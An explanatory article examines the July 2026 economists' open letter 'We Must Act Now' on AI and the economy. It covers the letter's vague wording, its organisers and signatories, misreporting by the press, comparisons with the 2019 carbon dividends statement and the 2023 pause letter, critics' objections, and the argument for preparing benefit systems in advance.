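# What the July 2026 economists' letter on AI asked governments and companies to do

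## What the letter says and who wrote it

*We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy* is an open letter that more than 200 economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers released on 13 July 2026. They write that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, and they ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, hosts it online and published a press release on 13 July.

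The letter is four sentences long and contains no policy. It proposes no tax, bill, new agency, sum of money or help for workers, and it does not mention a safety net (public programmes, such as unemployment insurance, that support people who lose income). Several of the demands that news reports attributed to the letter come from the press release or from headline writers.

### The four sentences

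The letter is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. Of those words, 52 are spent on predictions. The signatories first say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", but not what it would be more powerful at. They then write that this "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy", bigger than the Industrial Revolution but over "a vastly shorter time frame". Industrialisation took generations, but they don't say how long the new transformation would take. In the third sentence they give one example of what could go wrong, "large-scale job displacement", and one of what could go right, "major gains in living standards". Job displacement means that workers lose their jobs, or never get one, because a machine does the work.

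Each step in this forecast depends on the one before it. If AI becomes much more capable, the economy could change enormously, and if it does, many people could lose work, live better, or both. Someone who thinks mass unemployment is unlikely can therefore agree with all three sentences. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* notes that the wording is conditional throughout. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, also notes this and adds that the signatories give no estimate of net employment and no timetable for particular capabilities.

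Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology and work with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, declined Brynjolfsson's invitation to sign. He went through the text clause by clause in geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He found the hedges "may" and "could" too timid, because he thinks a transformation is somewhere between likely and certain. He found "vastly shorter" too strong, because he does not expect an unprecedented transformation by 2030. He also disliked that the letter listed the risks before the gains.

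The letter's request begins in the fourth sentence, where the verb changes from "could" to "must", and takes up the remaining 36 words. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand "the economics of transformative ...", a term for AI powerful enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They must also build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". The letter doesn't define these words, but in ordinary usage incentives are reasons, usually financial, for a company to choose one course over another, guardrails are limits on what it may do, and institutions are lasting organisations and rules.

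That sentence doesn't assign anyone a particular task. Presumably economists would do most of the understanding and governments most of the building, but a technology executive and a government minister could each read it as making guardrails the other's responsibility.

In economics, software "complements" a worker if it makes an hour of her work more valuable. This happens if a small firm buys software that reads and sorts receipts, and its only bookkeeper spends the hours she saves advising clients on their tax. If the software instead does the accounts from start to finish and the firm lets her go, it substitutes for her. She is then a case of job displacement, as is the trainee the firm would otherwise have taken on next year. The unemployment pay the bookkeeper draws while she looks for other work is part of the safety net.

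It is often hard to tell in advance whether a new AI system will replace workers or make their skills more useful. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who also declined to sign, gives the example of radiologists in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that radiologists would be gone within a few years. Instead, hiring and salaries in the field went up because AI made radiologists' skills more useful.

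The fourth sentence asks for the incentives, guardrails and institutions "needed to steer AI", which also limits it to the technology and how firms use it. Read strictly, it offers nothing to a bookkeeper who has already lost her job, unless "benefits society" is stretched to include her. In his own rewrite of the letter, McAfee kept the call to understand the economics of AI but dropped the signatories' aim of influencing which technology arrives. He asked instead for the capability to respond quickly to whatever problems AI brings.

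### The organisers

Brynjolfsson holds a chair at Stanford. Agrawal is a professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Cunningham is a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’* (Wong, 2026) describes METR as a nonprofit that analyses AI's potential risks. Korinek is a professor in the University of Virginia's economics department and its Darden School of Business.

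Korinek, one of the four people behind the letter, was on leave from the university when it came out and working at Anthropic, which sells AI, including the chatbot Claude. He had joined the company in March, according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), written for his business school, gives his title at Anthropic as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies. The lab's press release notes beside his name that he is on leave at Anthropic.

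Three of the four, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, also edited the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, so the phrase in the letter's fourth sentence is the name of a research field the organisers have been building. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that he wanted economists and policymakers to take AI's disruptive potential more seriously, in remarks reprinted in Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*.

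Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, wrote that he "had a hand in revising" the letter and could not have signed the initial version. He did not say which words he changed. Smith, who quotes him in Noahpinion, guesses that he changed the part about steering, because it is the main idea of *Power and Progress*, the book Acemoglu wrote with his fellow laureate Simon Johnson. The guess is reasonable, since Acemoglu named the letter's ending as his most important reason for signing and said he had been arguing for it for over a decade.

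### The remark about improvising

The line "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" is Korinek's own statement in the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It isn't in the letter, though many readers will have seen it presented that way. The press release also includes remarks by the other three organisers and by two signatories, Acemoglu and Michael Spence. Just before the line, Korinek says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years. He then adds that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

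The signatories write three sentences using "may" and "could", then switch to "must" without explaining why an uncertain forecast calls for action today. Reporters understandably wanted an explanation, and Korinek gives one. But the 200 people who signed the letter did not sign on to his argument, and whether it holds is a separate question.

Reuters ran the remark directly after its summary of the letter but attributed it to Korinek, so a careful reader could tell that it wasn't part of the letter. However, Reuters opened the same story by reporting that the signatories had called for new "policies and institutions". The word "policies" does not appear in the letter and comes from the lab's paraphrase in the press release.

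Wilson (2026), in *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, a story in a trade magazine for personnel managers, went further. The sentence about improvising appears directly under the headline without attribution, as if it were the economists' joint demand. Lower down, Wilson credits it to Korinek and correctly reports that the statement contains no specific legislative or regulatory proposals, so the headline is largely unsupported.

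Other reports made similar mistakes. Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026) attributes the remark in its title to Korinek, but the press release attributes it to Cunningham, as Wong and The Next Web correctly report. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) describes the signatories as making a "regulatory push", although the letter does not mention regulation. Buie-Moltz writes that they call for research and preparation on education, among other things, but the letter does not mention education either.

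In the press release, some people speaking for themselves ask for much more than the letter does. Agrawal says that the outcome depends on how we "re-architect our political and economic systems today". Brynjolfsson wants prosperity "for the many, not just the few", while the letter includes nothing about how to divide the gains. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the letter, asked in his own statement for "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving matters to market forces, as ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported.

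### The signatories

More than half of the initial signatories are economists, according to SiliconANGLE, and they do not usually agree with one another. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) places Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. Several signatories have held high office: Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, Jason Furman was President Obama's chief economic adviser, and Gina Raimondo was commerce secretary.

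Acemoglu and Johnson are the most surprising signatories, because both had long played down the threat of AI to jobs. Acemoglu has only partly changed his mind. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that he was surprised by how much AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had improved. He still calls it unrealistic that they will do 40 or 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, as Anthropic's chief executive has predicted. But he would "definitely" accept that AI can do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and he thinks that alone would cause huge disruption. The letter's forecast contains no numbers, so he could sign it alongside people who expect AI to do far more.

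Several technology leaders signed the letter, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Sarah Friar, the finance chief of OpenAI; Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind; the investors Vinod Khosla and Reid Hoffman; and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. SiliconANGLE counted nearly two dozen Anthropic and OpenAI employees, about a tenth of the signatories, including both companies' chief economists. The Decoder noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is himself a Nobel laureate, is not on the list.

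All of them signed as individuals. Silicon Canals stressed that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign as companies, and that a personal signature does not bind an employer. Friar's signature does not oblige OpenAI to publish what it knows about effects on jobs, slow a release, pay for retraining or back a particular law. People who work at these companies may well see what the technology can do before others do, but their employers also have strong reasons to sell it quickly, which matters when they ask for somebody to build guardrails.

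Reports differ on how many people signed. The press release gives more than 200 names and 16 Nobel laureates, and the Associated Press story carried by ABC News repeats both figures. Reuters and Wilson also give more than 200 names but 15 laureates, while Fortune (2026) gives 15 laureates and "almost 200" economists. None of them explains the difference. The counts may differ because the list was still growing while reporters wrote, although Fortune was using the lower figures a day after the release. By 15 July the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios. The shares of economists and company staff given above cover only the names on the list at its release.

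## How specific the letter is and why it was kept general

A legislator or chief executive can act on a policy request if it specifies who should act, which instrument to use, what should trigger the policy, who should pay, and by when to act. An instrument is a tool such as a tax, a subsidy or a ban. A trigger is a condition set in advance, such as unemployment reaching a certain rate.

An economist who wants wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, could ask Congress to pay such workers half the difference for two years in any state where unemployment passes 6 per cent. She could also ask for the scheme to be funded by a payroll tax and ready by January 2028. These details are invented, but a committee could vote on a request this specific, and its opponents would know what it proposed.

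By this standard the July letter answers only one of the five questions, and only loosely. The signatories name who must act, but "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" covers everyone from a central banker to the founder of a two-person start-up. For instruments they offer "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", categories broad enough to include opposite policies. A tax break for firms that hire trainees is an incentive, and so is a tax break for firms that buy software to replace them. They set no trigger and don't mention cost. They want work to start "now" but set no deadline, as the ten years in the opening sentence are a forecast about AI.

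The central request in the 2023 open letter on pausing AI training is far more specific than these 88 words, though it takes up only three sentences and about 50 words.

### Two letters with definite requests

In January 2019 a group of prominent American economists published the *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*. They asked for a tax on carbon emissions to correct a market failure. Prices mislead people when they leave out harm to others, and a power station that burns coal does not pay for the damage its emissions do. The tax would rise every year until the country met its emissions goals, and the government would return all the money to citizens in equal lump sums. The signatories expected most families to receive more than they lost through higher energy prices.

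They also wanted a border adjustment. Importers of carbon-intensive goods would pay the tax and exporters would get a rebate, so that manufacturers had less reason to move abroad (Kaufman 2019, *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*).

Even the 2019 statement left out what Kaufman says are arguably the two most consequential decisions, the annual tax rates and which other policies to add, change or drop. The rate matters a great deal. He cites research in which a tax starting at $50 a ton in 2020 and rising 2 per cent a year could cut US emissions to between 39 and 46 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. An economist who wanted $20 a ton and one who wanted $100 could both have signed. Kaufman also reads the promise to return all the revenue as a way to avoid the argument over how big government should be, which economists can't resolve. The 2019 drafters therefore also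 won some agreement by leaving questions open, but those questions were about a policy they had named.

Congress never passed the tax. Its main climate law since then, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied on tax credits and other subsidies.

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023 its signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to the German broadcaster DW, they said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. This set a condition for government action, but the signatories did not define "quickly".

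Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers considered a good proxy. A regulator could have enforced such a threshold. The organisers wrote little about the drawbacks of a pause, beyond arguing that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

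The labs did not pause, and no government made them. The organisers had also hoped to build political will for slower measures, and within days they said UNESCO had used their letter to press its member states on AI ethics. In July 2026, about two weeks after the economists' letter, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request, asking for Washington's help in building a plan to slow AI down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the employees wanted the ability to slow down, which is a weaker demand than an immediate pause.

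| | *We Must Act Now* (2026) | Carbon dividends statement (2019) | Pause letter (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders | The US government, by implication | All AI labs, or governments if the labs fail to |
| Instrument | "Incentives, guardrails, and institutions" | Carbon tax, border adjustment, equal rebates | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
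| Trigger | None | Tax rises yearly until the country meets its emissions goals | Moratorium if the labs do not pause quickly |
| Who pays | Not stated | Emitters and energy buyers, with the revenue going back to citizens | Not stated, though the delay would fall on the labs |
| By when | "Now" | Immediately, with no date or tax rate | Immediately, for at least six months |
| Result | No known policy list from the organisers by early December 2026 | No federal carbon tax | No pause |

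One group asked for a carbon tax and another for a six-month pause, and neither got what it asked for. Two failures are too few to show that general letters do better, and anyone can check whether a specific request was met. It's hard to see what would count as following or ignoring the July 2026 letter.

Perhaps they never meant the letter to work that way. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023, says it meant that statement to establish a consensus, unlike the pause letter, which called for a specific policy on a clear time frame. Most of *We Must Act Now* also reads like a consensus statement, but in the last sentence the signatories add a demand without choosing a policy.

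### How the wording came about

Acemoglu helped revise the draft, which gave him more influence than most signatories of such letters have. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the 2023 pause letter with advice from a few AI experts and heads of nonprofits, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign.

Axios reported that the organisers won such broad agreement "by keeping the statement tight and vague". This is the reporter's explanation, not an organiser's, but it is very plausible. Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen would probably not agree on a tax, so at least one of them would not have signed a letter that named one.

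The explanation doesn't account for the word "steer", though. Andrew McAfee wrote in geekway that the closing call to steer AI was the real obstacle for him. The economist David Henderson, in *This is something*, agrees with the letter's forecast but finds "steer" its most troubling word because it sounds to him like government control. If the organisers had only wanted as many signatures as possible, they could have cut that clause, but they would have risked losing Acemoglu, who gave it as his main reason for signing. They chose his signature over those of some free-market economists, so the letter is less neutral than "vague" suggests.

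Nor was vagueness what put McAfee off. In his own rewrite he names no instrument, trigger, cost or date either.

The wording is probably also general because economists don't yet agree on what to recommend. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a critic of the letter, described the usual procedure on a podcast from the libertarian Cato Institute. An economist who wants regulation should document a market failure, show how a rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. Cochrane said he was a little embarrassed for his fellow economists because nobody had named the market failure.

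The carbon economists could name a carbon tax in their first recommendation. Kaufman counted three and a half of their five recommendations as basic principles on which economists hardly disagree. Economists of left and right had spent decades studying the carbon tax, and AI policy has no equivalent. Cunningham's remark about driving in the fog fits this explanation better than the explanation that the letter was kept general to win signatures. Both explanations are probably true, since a group that included Krugman and Cowen would have struggled to agree on a policy even with better evidence.

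### What the signatories think they signed

Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, signed the letter and then told Guggenheim that it was too weak, because it "doesn't establish any principle that the government should seek". The principle he wants is that companies can choose how they design AI systems, and should design them to augment workers rather than replace them.

The signatories come closer to Kurz's principle than he allows, since they want AI that "complements humans". But Kurz says whose choice it is. Under his principle, a company that builds a system to replace bookkeepers, when it could have built one to help them, has made the wrong decision. A reader of the letter can't tell whether that company has done anything wrong.

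Acemoglu reads the same words as a criticism of the AI industry. In a post that Axios quotes, he calls the companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across almost all mental work, "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". In his view, steering therefore has to come first. MIT's Stone Center, whose co-directors signed the letter, quoted only the closing sentence in its website announcement and left out the forecast.

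Cunningham, by contrast, asks in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release for "a coordinated effort to bring clarity to a confusing situation", which is a research programme. In the same release, Agrawal objects to relying on institutions that earlier generations built for a world without machines that predict so well. Someone could support Cunningham's research, think Acemoglu's redirection is a mistake, and still sign the letter in good conscience.

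The differences are just as wide on guardrails. Ryan Bourne, who hosted Cochrane on the Cato podcast, said at least two signatories, whom he didn't name, favour making developers of the most advanced AI models convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies do now. Yet Cowen also signed, as did his colleague Alex Tabarrok, whom Henderson considers the more free-market of the two. Henderson was disappointed in both. One law probably wouldn't satisfy all four of these signatories, but they could all sign a letter that used the word "guardrails".

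### Smith's reason for not signing

Noah Smith refused to sign because he did not know what he would be endorsing. He wrote on 15 July that the organisers might later release a second statement with policies in it. Few people would check who had signed which statement, he argued, so the public would link those policies with everyone who had signed the first, including people who had refused to sign the second. He said he would consider signing if the organisers added specifics, though he suspected he would dislike them, because he thinks steering AI is unworkable.

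Smith's fear that readers would blur the distinction looks well founded, because journalists were already blurring a simpler one. The letter did not specify an instrument, but Reuters said it called for policies, SiliconANGLE said regulation, and Wilson said workforce policies. Wilson's story also opened with the economists urging governments and employers to build "labour-market safeguards", though the letter mentions neither employers nor such safeguards.

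Lichtenberg correctly said that the letter was not a policy platform, but he described it as a demand for "the infrastructure to see clearly". That description includes the request to understand AI's effects but omits the request to steer it. His headline had hundreds of economists admitting that they were "flying blind", a phrase that isn't in the letter and that Brynjolfsson had used at the launch of a jobs dashboard. If reporters with an 88-word text in front of them attributed things to the signatories that they had not written, the public would probably confuse two lists of names.

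The organisers do not appear to have released the second statement, or any agenda or list of policies, by early December 2026, so nobody who signed in July has had to decide whether to reject one. On 12 August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab featured a revised paper on AI and young workers' jobs. On 4 September the National Bureau of Economic Research published Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026), *The Economics of Transformative AI*, but the bureau bars policy recommendations from the research it publishes, so the book is unlikely to set out a policy agenda. Only five months have passed since the letter, and the organisers could still produce a list.

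Signatories can also protect themselves by saying publicly what they meant, as Kurz and Acemoglu did. Some signatories of the pause letter hedged in the same way in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute replied that it had never needed all of them to agree with it "a hundred percent". Speaking publicly helps signatories whom reporters call much more than it helps an assistant professor far down a list of nearly 2,000 names.

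The economist Brad DeLong reposted Smith's essay with his own comments in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (DeLong, 2026). He shares the suspicion, arguing that people who begin by asking everyone to agree that something must be done usually have a specific action in mind that they don't think others will accept yet. But he isn't sure he would have refused to sign, because the letter "seems like such a slender thing". His own objection is that "Act now to understand" seems self-contradictory, since he thinks thought should come first, then rough consensus, then action.

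DeLong's hesitation points to a problem with Smith's rule. Anyone who followed the rule strictly could never sign a general statement, because its organisers could always add policies later. Economists could sign only statements like the one on carbon dividends, which require them to agree on a policy first. Smith might accept that, but it would prevent economists from jointly warning about a problem before they had agreed on a solution.

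### Karpf's criticism

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the letter's wording hardly matters. In his essay *On the Strategic Function of Anodyne Statements*, he argues that the value of AI companies depends on what he calls "futurity", a shared sense that they are building whatever comes next. To maintain it, they need a steady supply of stories about how fast AI is changing the world. If a couple of months pass without one, a new manifesto or open letter appears. In his view, the July letter serves this purpose through its urgent title and its list of Nobel laureates, several of them known sceptics. The New York Times ran the headline "Nearly 200 Economists and Tech Leaders Warn of A.I. Threats".

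The Anthropic and OpenAI employees on the list give Karpf some support, as does Korinek's job at Anthropic. Guggenheim reported the day after the letter's release that both companies were preparing to go public. Cochrane made a similar point on the Cato podcast, saying that AI companies need investors and aren't making money, so it suits them to have people believe that AI will be incredibly powerful. He suspected a second motive, since a company that has spent $100 billion on a model has reason to welcome regulation that keeps newcomers out.

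None of this shows that the companies were behind the letter. Karpf explains who gains from it, but offers no evidence that anyone in the industry commissioned it or chose its timing. Acemoglu's involvement is also hard for Karpf to explain, because a public relations department would be unlikely to promote AI by recruiting someone who says the industry's central project is to displace people from meaningful work.

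Karpf could reply that even hostile attention keeps the subject in the news. He does count *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI would probably doom humanity without very skilful diplomacy, as part of the same publicity. But if a forecast of human extinction counts as advertising for AI, it's hard to think of a warning that wouldn't, and his theory gives readers no way to tell a sincere warning from a commercial one. The Future of Life Institute, facing the same charge over the pause letter in 2023, conceded that it might be wrong about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. That is a reasonable defence of issuing a warning, but it doesn't settle who profits from the publicity.

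Karpf also calls the letter "a request for research funding". He imagines political scientists warning that American elections might become less competitive and concluding that governments should fund more political science. Cochrane also read the letter as a call for subsidies, given that it came from a university lab that studies the digital economy. The signatories don't ask for money. But the guess has some basis, because they put understanding the economics of AI first among their demands, and Brynjolfsson has said that better data is one of his highest priorities.

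Smith sees Acemoglu's programme behind the letter, Karpf sees publicity and research grants, and Cochrane sees established companies keeping out competitors. DeLong called it "some kind of marketing funnel for one faction's agenda" and then asked which faction. He can't tell from the text because it names no tax or regulator. Naming one would have shown who stood to gain, as the carbon economists' rebates did. Without that, the critics have to reason from what they already suspect about the signatories.

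Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, gives the best answer to Karpf. He agrees that the letter can seem "fairly anodyne", like most statements that 200 people are willing to sign, but he finds it newsworthy that the signatories include former sceptics such as Acemoglu and Johnson. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists about AI and jobs, and half of them expected no net change. If economists of that standing are becoming more worried, the list of signatories is more informative than the letter's text. Readers still have to look up what each signatory has said elsewhere to find out how worried they are, and about what.

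## The argument for preparing before the disruption

Anton Korinek's remark about improvising, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, is the nearest thing the July letter has to an argument for acting before the evidence is in. With one unstated premise filled in, he argues as follows:

1. Steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt.
2. AI may give them only a few years.
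3. Good institutions take years to build, so nobody can improvise them in the middle of a transformation.
4. A government that waits for certainty will therefore act too late.

The argument depends on institutions being slow to build, though Korinek doesn't say how long they take. If a government could set up a working benefit scheme in a month, a few years would be enough time to prepare.

The historical evidence is the strongest part of the argument. DeLong says that since 1870, a wave of new technology has usually taken 30 years to spread through the economy. But having decades to adjust didn't always help the workers affected. He dates the collapse in demand for hand-textile workers to between 1775 and 1850, and even at that pace, the value of what handloom weavers made plummeted. He worries that AI could do the same thing faster.

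The claim that AI will move faster is a forecast. DeLong allows that it might take 10 years instead of 30, but he isn't convinced. Korinek's own research doesn't settle the matter either, because it attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI makes the economy 1.6 per cent larger than it would otherwise be and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and his colleagues point out that AI's fairly muted effects on the job market so far fit both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one.

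In September 2026 Korinek said that the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities and use were growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Governments that wait for that evidence may not get a clear answer by 2028. His colleagues at Anthropic warn that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs, and the scenarios in their model hardly diverge before then. The bigger problem with waiting is the time it takes to build new programs. If a new benefit system takes three years to build, a government that waits two years for a clear signal won't have it until late 2031.

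Korinek gave more detail in an interview for the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine than in the press release. Asked what policymakers should do now, he proposed scenario planning (Sablik 2025, *Anton Korinek*). Governments would plan for the more radical outcomes, watch how AI develops, and then "activate the right plan". This is a milder proposal than "we cannot improvise" suggests, because it leaves the choice of policy until later. Governments would still have to build some things in advance, such as the computer systems needed for any plan to pay people.

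His phrase "waiting for certainty" also makes his opponents look less reasonable than they are. They want to see some of the damage, or some sign of it, before paying to prevent it, but none of them insists on certainty.

### What preparing costs

A simple rule shows where the two sides part. A government should prepare if the chance of fast disruption, multiplied by the avoidable loss, is greater than the cost of preparing:

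p × L > C

Here p is the chance, C is the cost, and L is the avoidable loss, meaning the part of the damage that preparation would prevent and a late response would not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of fast disruption and that preparing would avoid a loss of $500 billion if it happened. Preparing is then worth up to $100 billion, so spending $20 billion to replace the old computers that handle benefits and to train staff is easily justified. A policy that also costs $20 billion to run but slows the spread of useful AI, at a cost of $150 billion in lost growth, would not be justified, because its total cost is $170 billion.

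The first policy is worth having if the chance of disruption is above 4 per cent, and the second if it is above 34 per cent. Two economists who both put the chance at 20 per cent can therefore disagree about whether to "act now", because one is thinking of computers and the other of restrictions on AI. According to Axios's summary of the case against the letter, AI could raise living standards so much that governments might block enormous benefits by acting pre-emptively.

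So the dispute is largely about what preparing costs. But someone who puts the chance of disruption at 1 per cent would value preparation at $5 billion and reject even the computers. The value of preparing also depends on how quickly governments can react once trouble starts, which we can check. If they can react quickly, a late response would prevent most of the damage, so the loss avoided by preparing early would be much smaller than $500 billion.

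### Unemployment insurance in 2020

In March 2020 the United States had to support millions of people who had suddenly lost their work. American states run their own unemployment insurance programmes under federal guidelines, so Congress could change the benefits but the states had to pay them out. The CARES Act, which Congress passed on 27 March, added $600 a week to each recipient's benefit until the end of July. It also extended cover to the self-employed and others who didn't normally qualify, and gave up to 13 more weeks to people who had used up their regular benefits.

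The $600 was a flat sum because ageing state mainframes could not calculate a different payment for each worker, according to Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020). Congress picked a figure that, added to the usual state benefit, would replace the whole wage of an average worker. Many workers earn less than the average, and they could receive more than their old pay. For example, a hypothetical shop assistant who had earned $450 a week and qualified for $225 in state benefit would have received $825.

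Congress knew about this. The Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020) recorded that 47 Republican senators voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings, but that states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems. The supplement lasted four months, so it would have ended before a cap was ready, in late September at the earliest.

Even the simple version was slow. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) found that, after the law passed, states took an average of 25 days to make the first $600 payment, 38 days to pay the newly eligible and 50 days to pay people whose regular benefits had run out. For one of these programmes, the fastest state took 3 days and the slowest took 111.

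The auditors also checked 12 high-risk states against the normal standard that 87 per cent of claimants should get their first payment within 21 days. None could show that it had met this standard for the newly eligible, and only Illinois met it for the $600. One claimant had lost his home and his car by the time he got his money.

In moving quickly, two in five states skipped checks that the federal government required, such as comparing claims with employers' lists of new hires. The auditors estimated that at least $39.2 billion in improper payments, including fraud, was at risk of going undetected. They assumed that 10 per cent of the $392 billion sent to the states was improper, so the figure is rough.

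The comparison between states is the best evidence that preparing helped. Nextgov's *Legacy tech hindered delivery of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, IG finds* (2021) reported that states with modern systems launched the new programmes "significantly faster", and that the auditors found a "clear correlation" between modernisation and the time to first payment. States that had bought new systems may also have had more staff or better managers, so the correlation doesn't prove that the computers made the difference. But given what the old systems could not do, it is hard to believe that the computers didn't matter.

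This partly supports Korinek. The programme Congress improvised was late, crude and leaky, but improvising was possible, and hundreds of billions of dollars reached people who needed them. The pandemic was also far more sudden than anything Korinek expects from AI. New claims rose to ten times their earlier level within two or three weeks, while even his extreme scenario takes years to unfold. A state that used those years could do a lot to prepare.

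Six years after the pandemic began, the work of fixing unemployment insurance isn't finished, even though its failures are well documented and there is no real dispute about the remedy. The Government Accountability Office put the programme on its high-risk list in June 2022, and the Labor Department responded with a plan to transform the system, according to a later report by the department's Office of Inspector General. In June 2026, Anthropic said many states still ran the programme on legacy systems. This slow progress is better evidence than the delays of 2020 that institutions take years to build.

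However, better computer systems for paying benefits would help in any recession, whether or not AI caused it, and building them doesn't require anyone to predict which jobs AI will replace. The 2020 case supports cheap, general preparation, but not the view that governments should steer the technology.

### Reacting as problems appear

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments should wait. On the Cato Institute podcast he said that "one can react to these things in real time if and when they occur". He compared AI to aviation. Aeroplanes were dangerous at first, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. When problems came up, people worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it.

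He also thinks the feared problem probably won't come. People predicted mass unemployment from the printing press, the steam engine and the tractor, and each time the workers found other things to do. He accepts that some people will lose their jobs and some wages will fall, as the skilled weavers' wages did. But he sees no crisis in an economy with, by his figure, 4.1 per cent unemployment.

Most of his argument, though, is about the harm that intervention can do. He believes that governments usually slow a new technology down to protect somebody, often with political influence. He said vague fears shut off nuclear power for a generation and kept genetically modified food out of Europe. He also criticised an executive order on AI and jobs by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. He called two of its ideas for study, subsidised employment and worker-owned firms, "the same old answers in search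 of a new question". He argued that if California made it harder to fire people in the name of preparing for AI, employers would hire fewer of them, which would be the worst result when many people need new jobs.

This is a good warning about one kind of preparation, but Cochrane is less convincing when he argues that reacting works. Aviation grew over decades, so engineers had time to learn from one crash before many more aircraft took off. Cochrane expects AI to be slow as well ("It'll take a long time"), and if he's right, governments can probably cope by reacting. But his confidence in reacting depends on that forecast, just as Korinek's alarm depends on his own. Cochrane doesn't explain how a state that needed 50 days to send out a cheque would react in real time if AI moved faster than he expects.

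He also made an exception. When his host, Ryan Bourne, mentioned the advance purchase orders for mRNA vaccines during the pandemic, Cochrane agreed that this was "a great one". Those orders committed public money before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Waiting for trial results would have saved money if the vaccines had failed, but caused much larger losses if they had succeeded. This is the p × L > C argument, and Cochrane accepts it where the cost is modest and the policy speeds up the technology.

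Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, takes a position between Cochrane's and Korinek's. In geekway, he calls the letter's approach "upstream governance", by which he means building rules and institutions before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. He objects that the effects may be small, citing rising software job postings and growing median income as signs of this. He adds that existing institutions may be able to handle the effects, and that some of the new rules may be bad ideas. He wonders how many signatories of the 2023 pause letter still think a pause would have been wise.

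Unlike Cochrane, McAfee concedes in his alternative letter that AI's "benefits and shocks might come quickly" because the technology is improving so fast. He keeps the words "must act now" but asks for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" rather than for steering.

A government has to build the ability to respond quickly before it needs it, as states without that ability found in 2020. A state that replaces its benefit mainframe this year does what both McAfee and Korinek ask. They would disagree much more about a rule that told companies which kinds of AI to develop.

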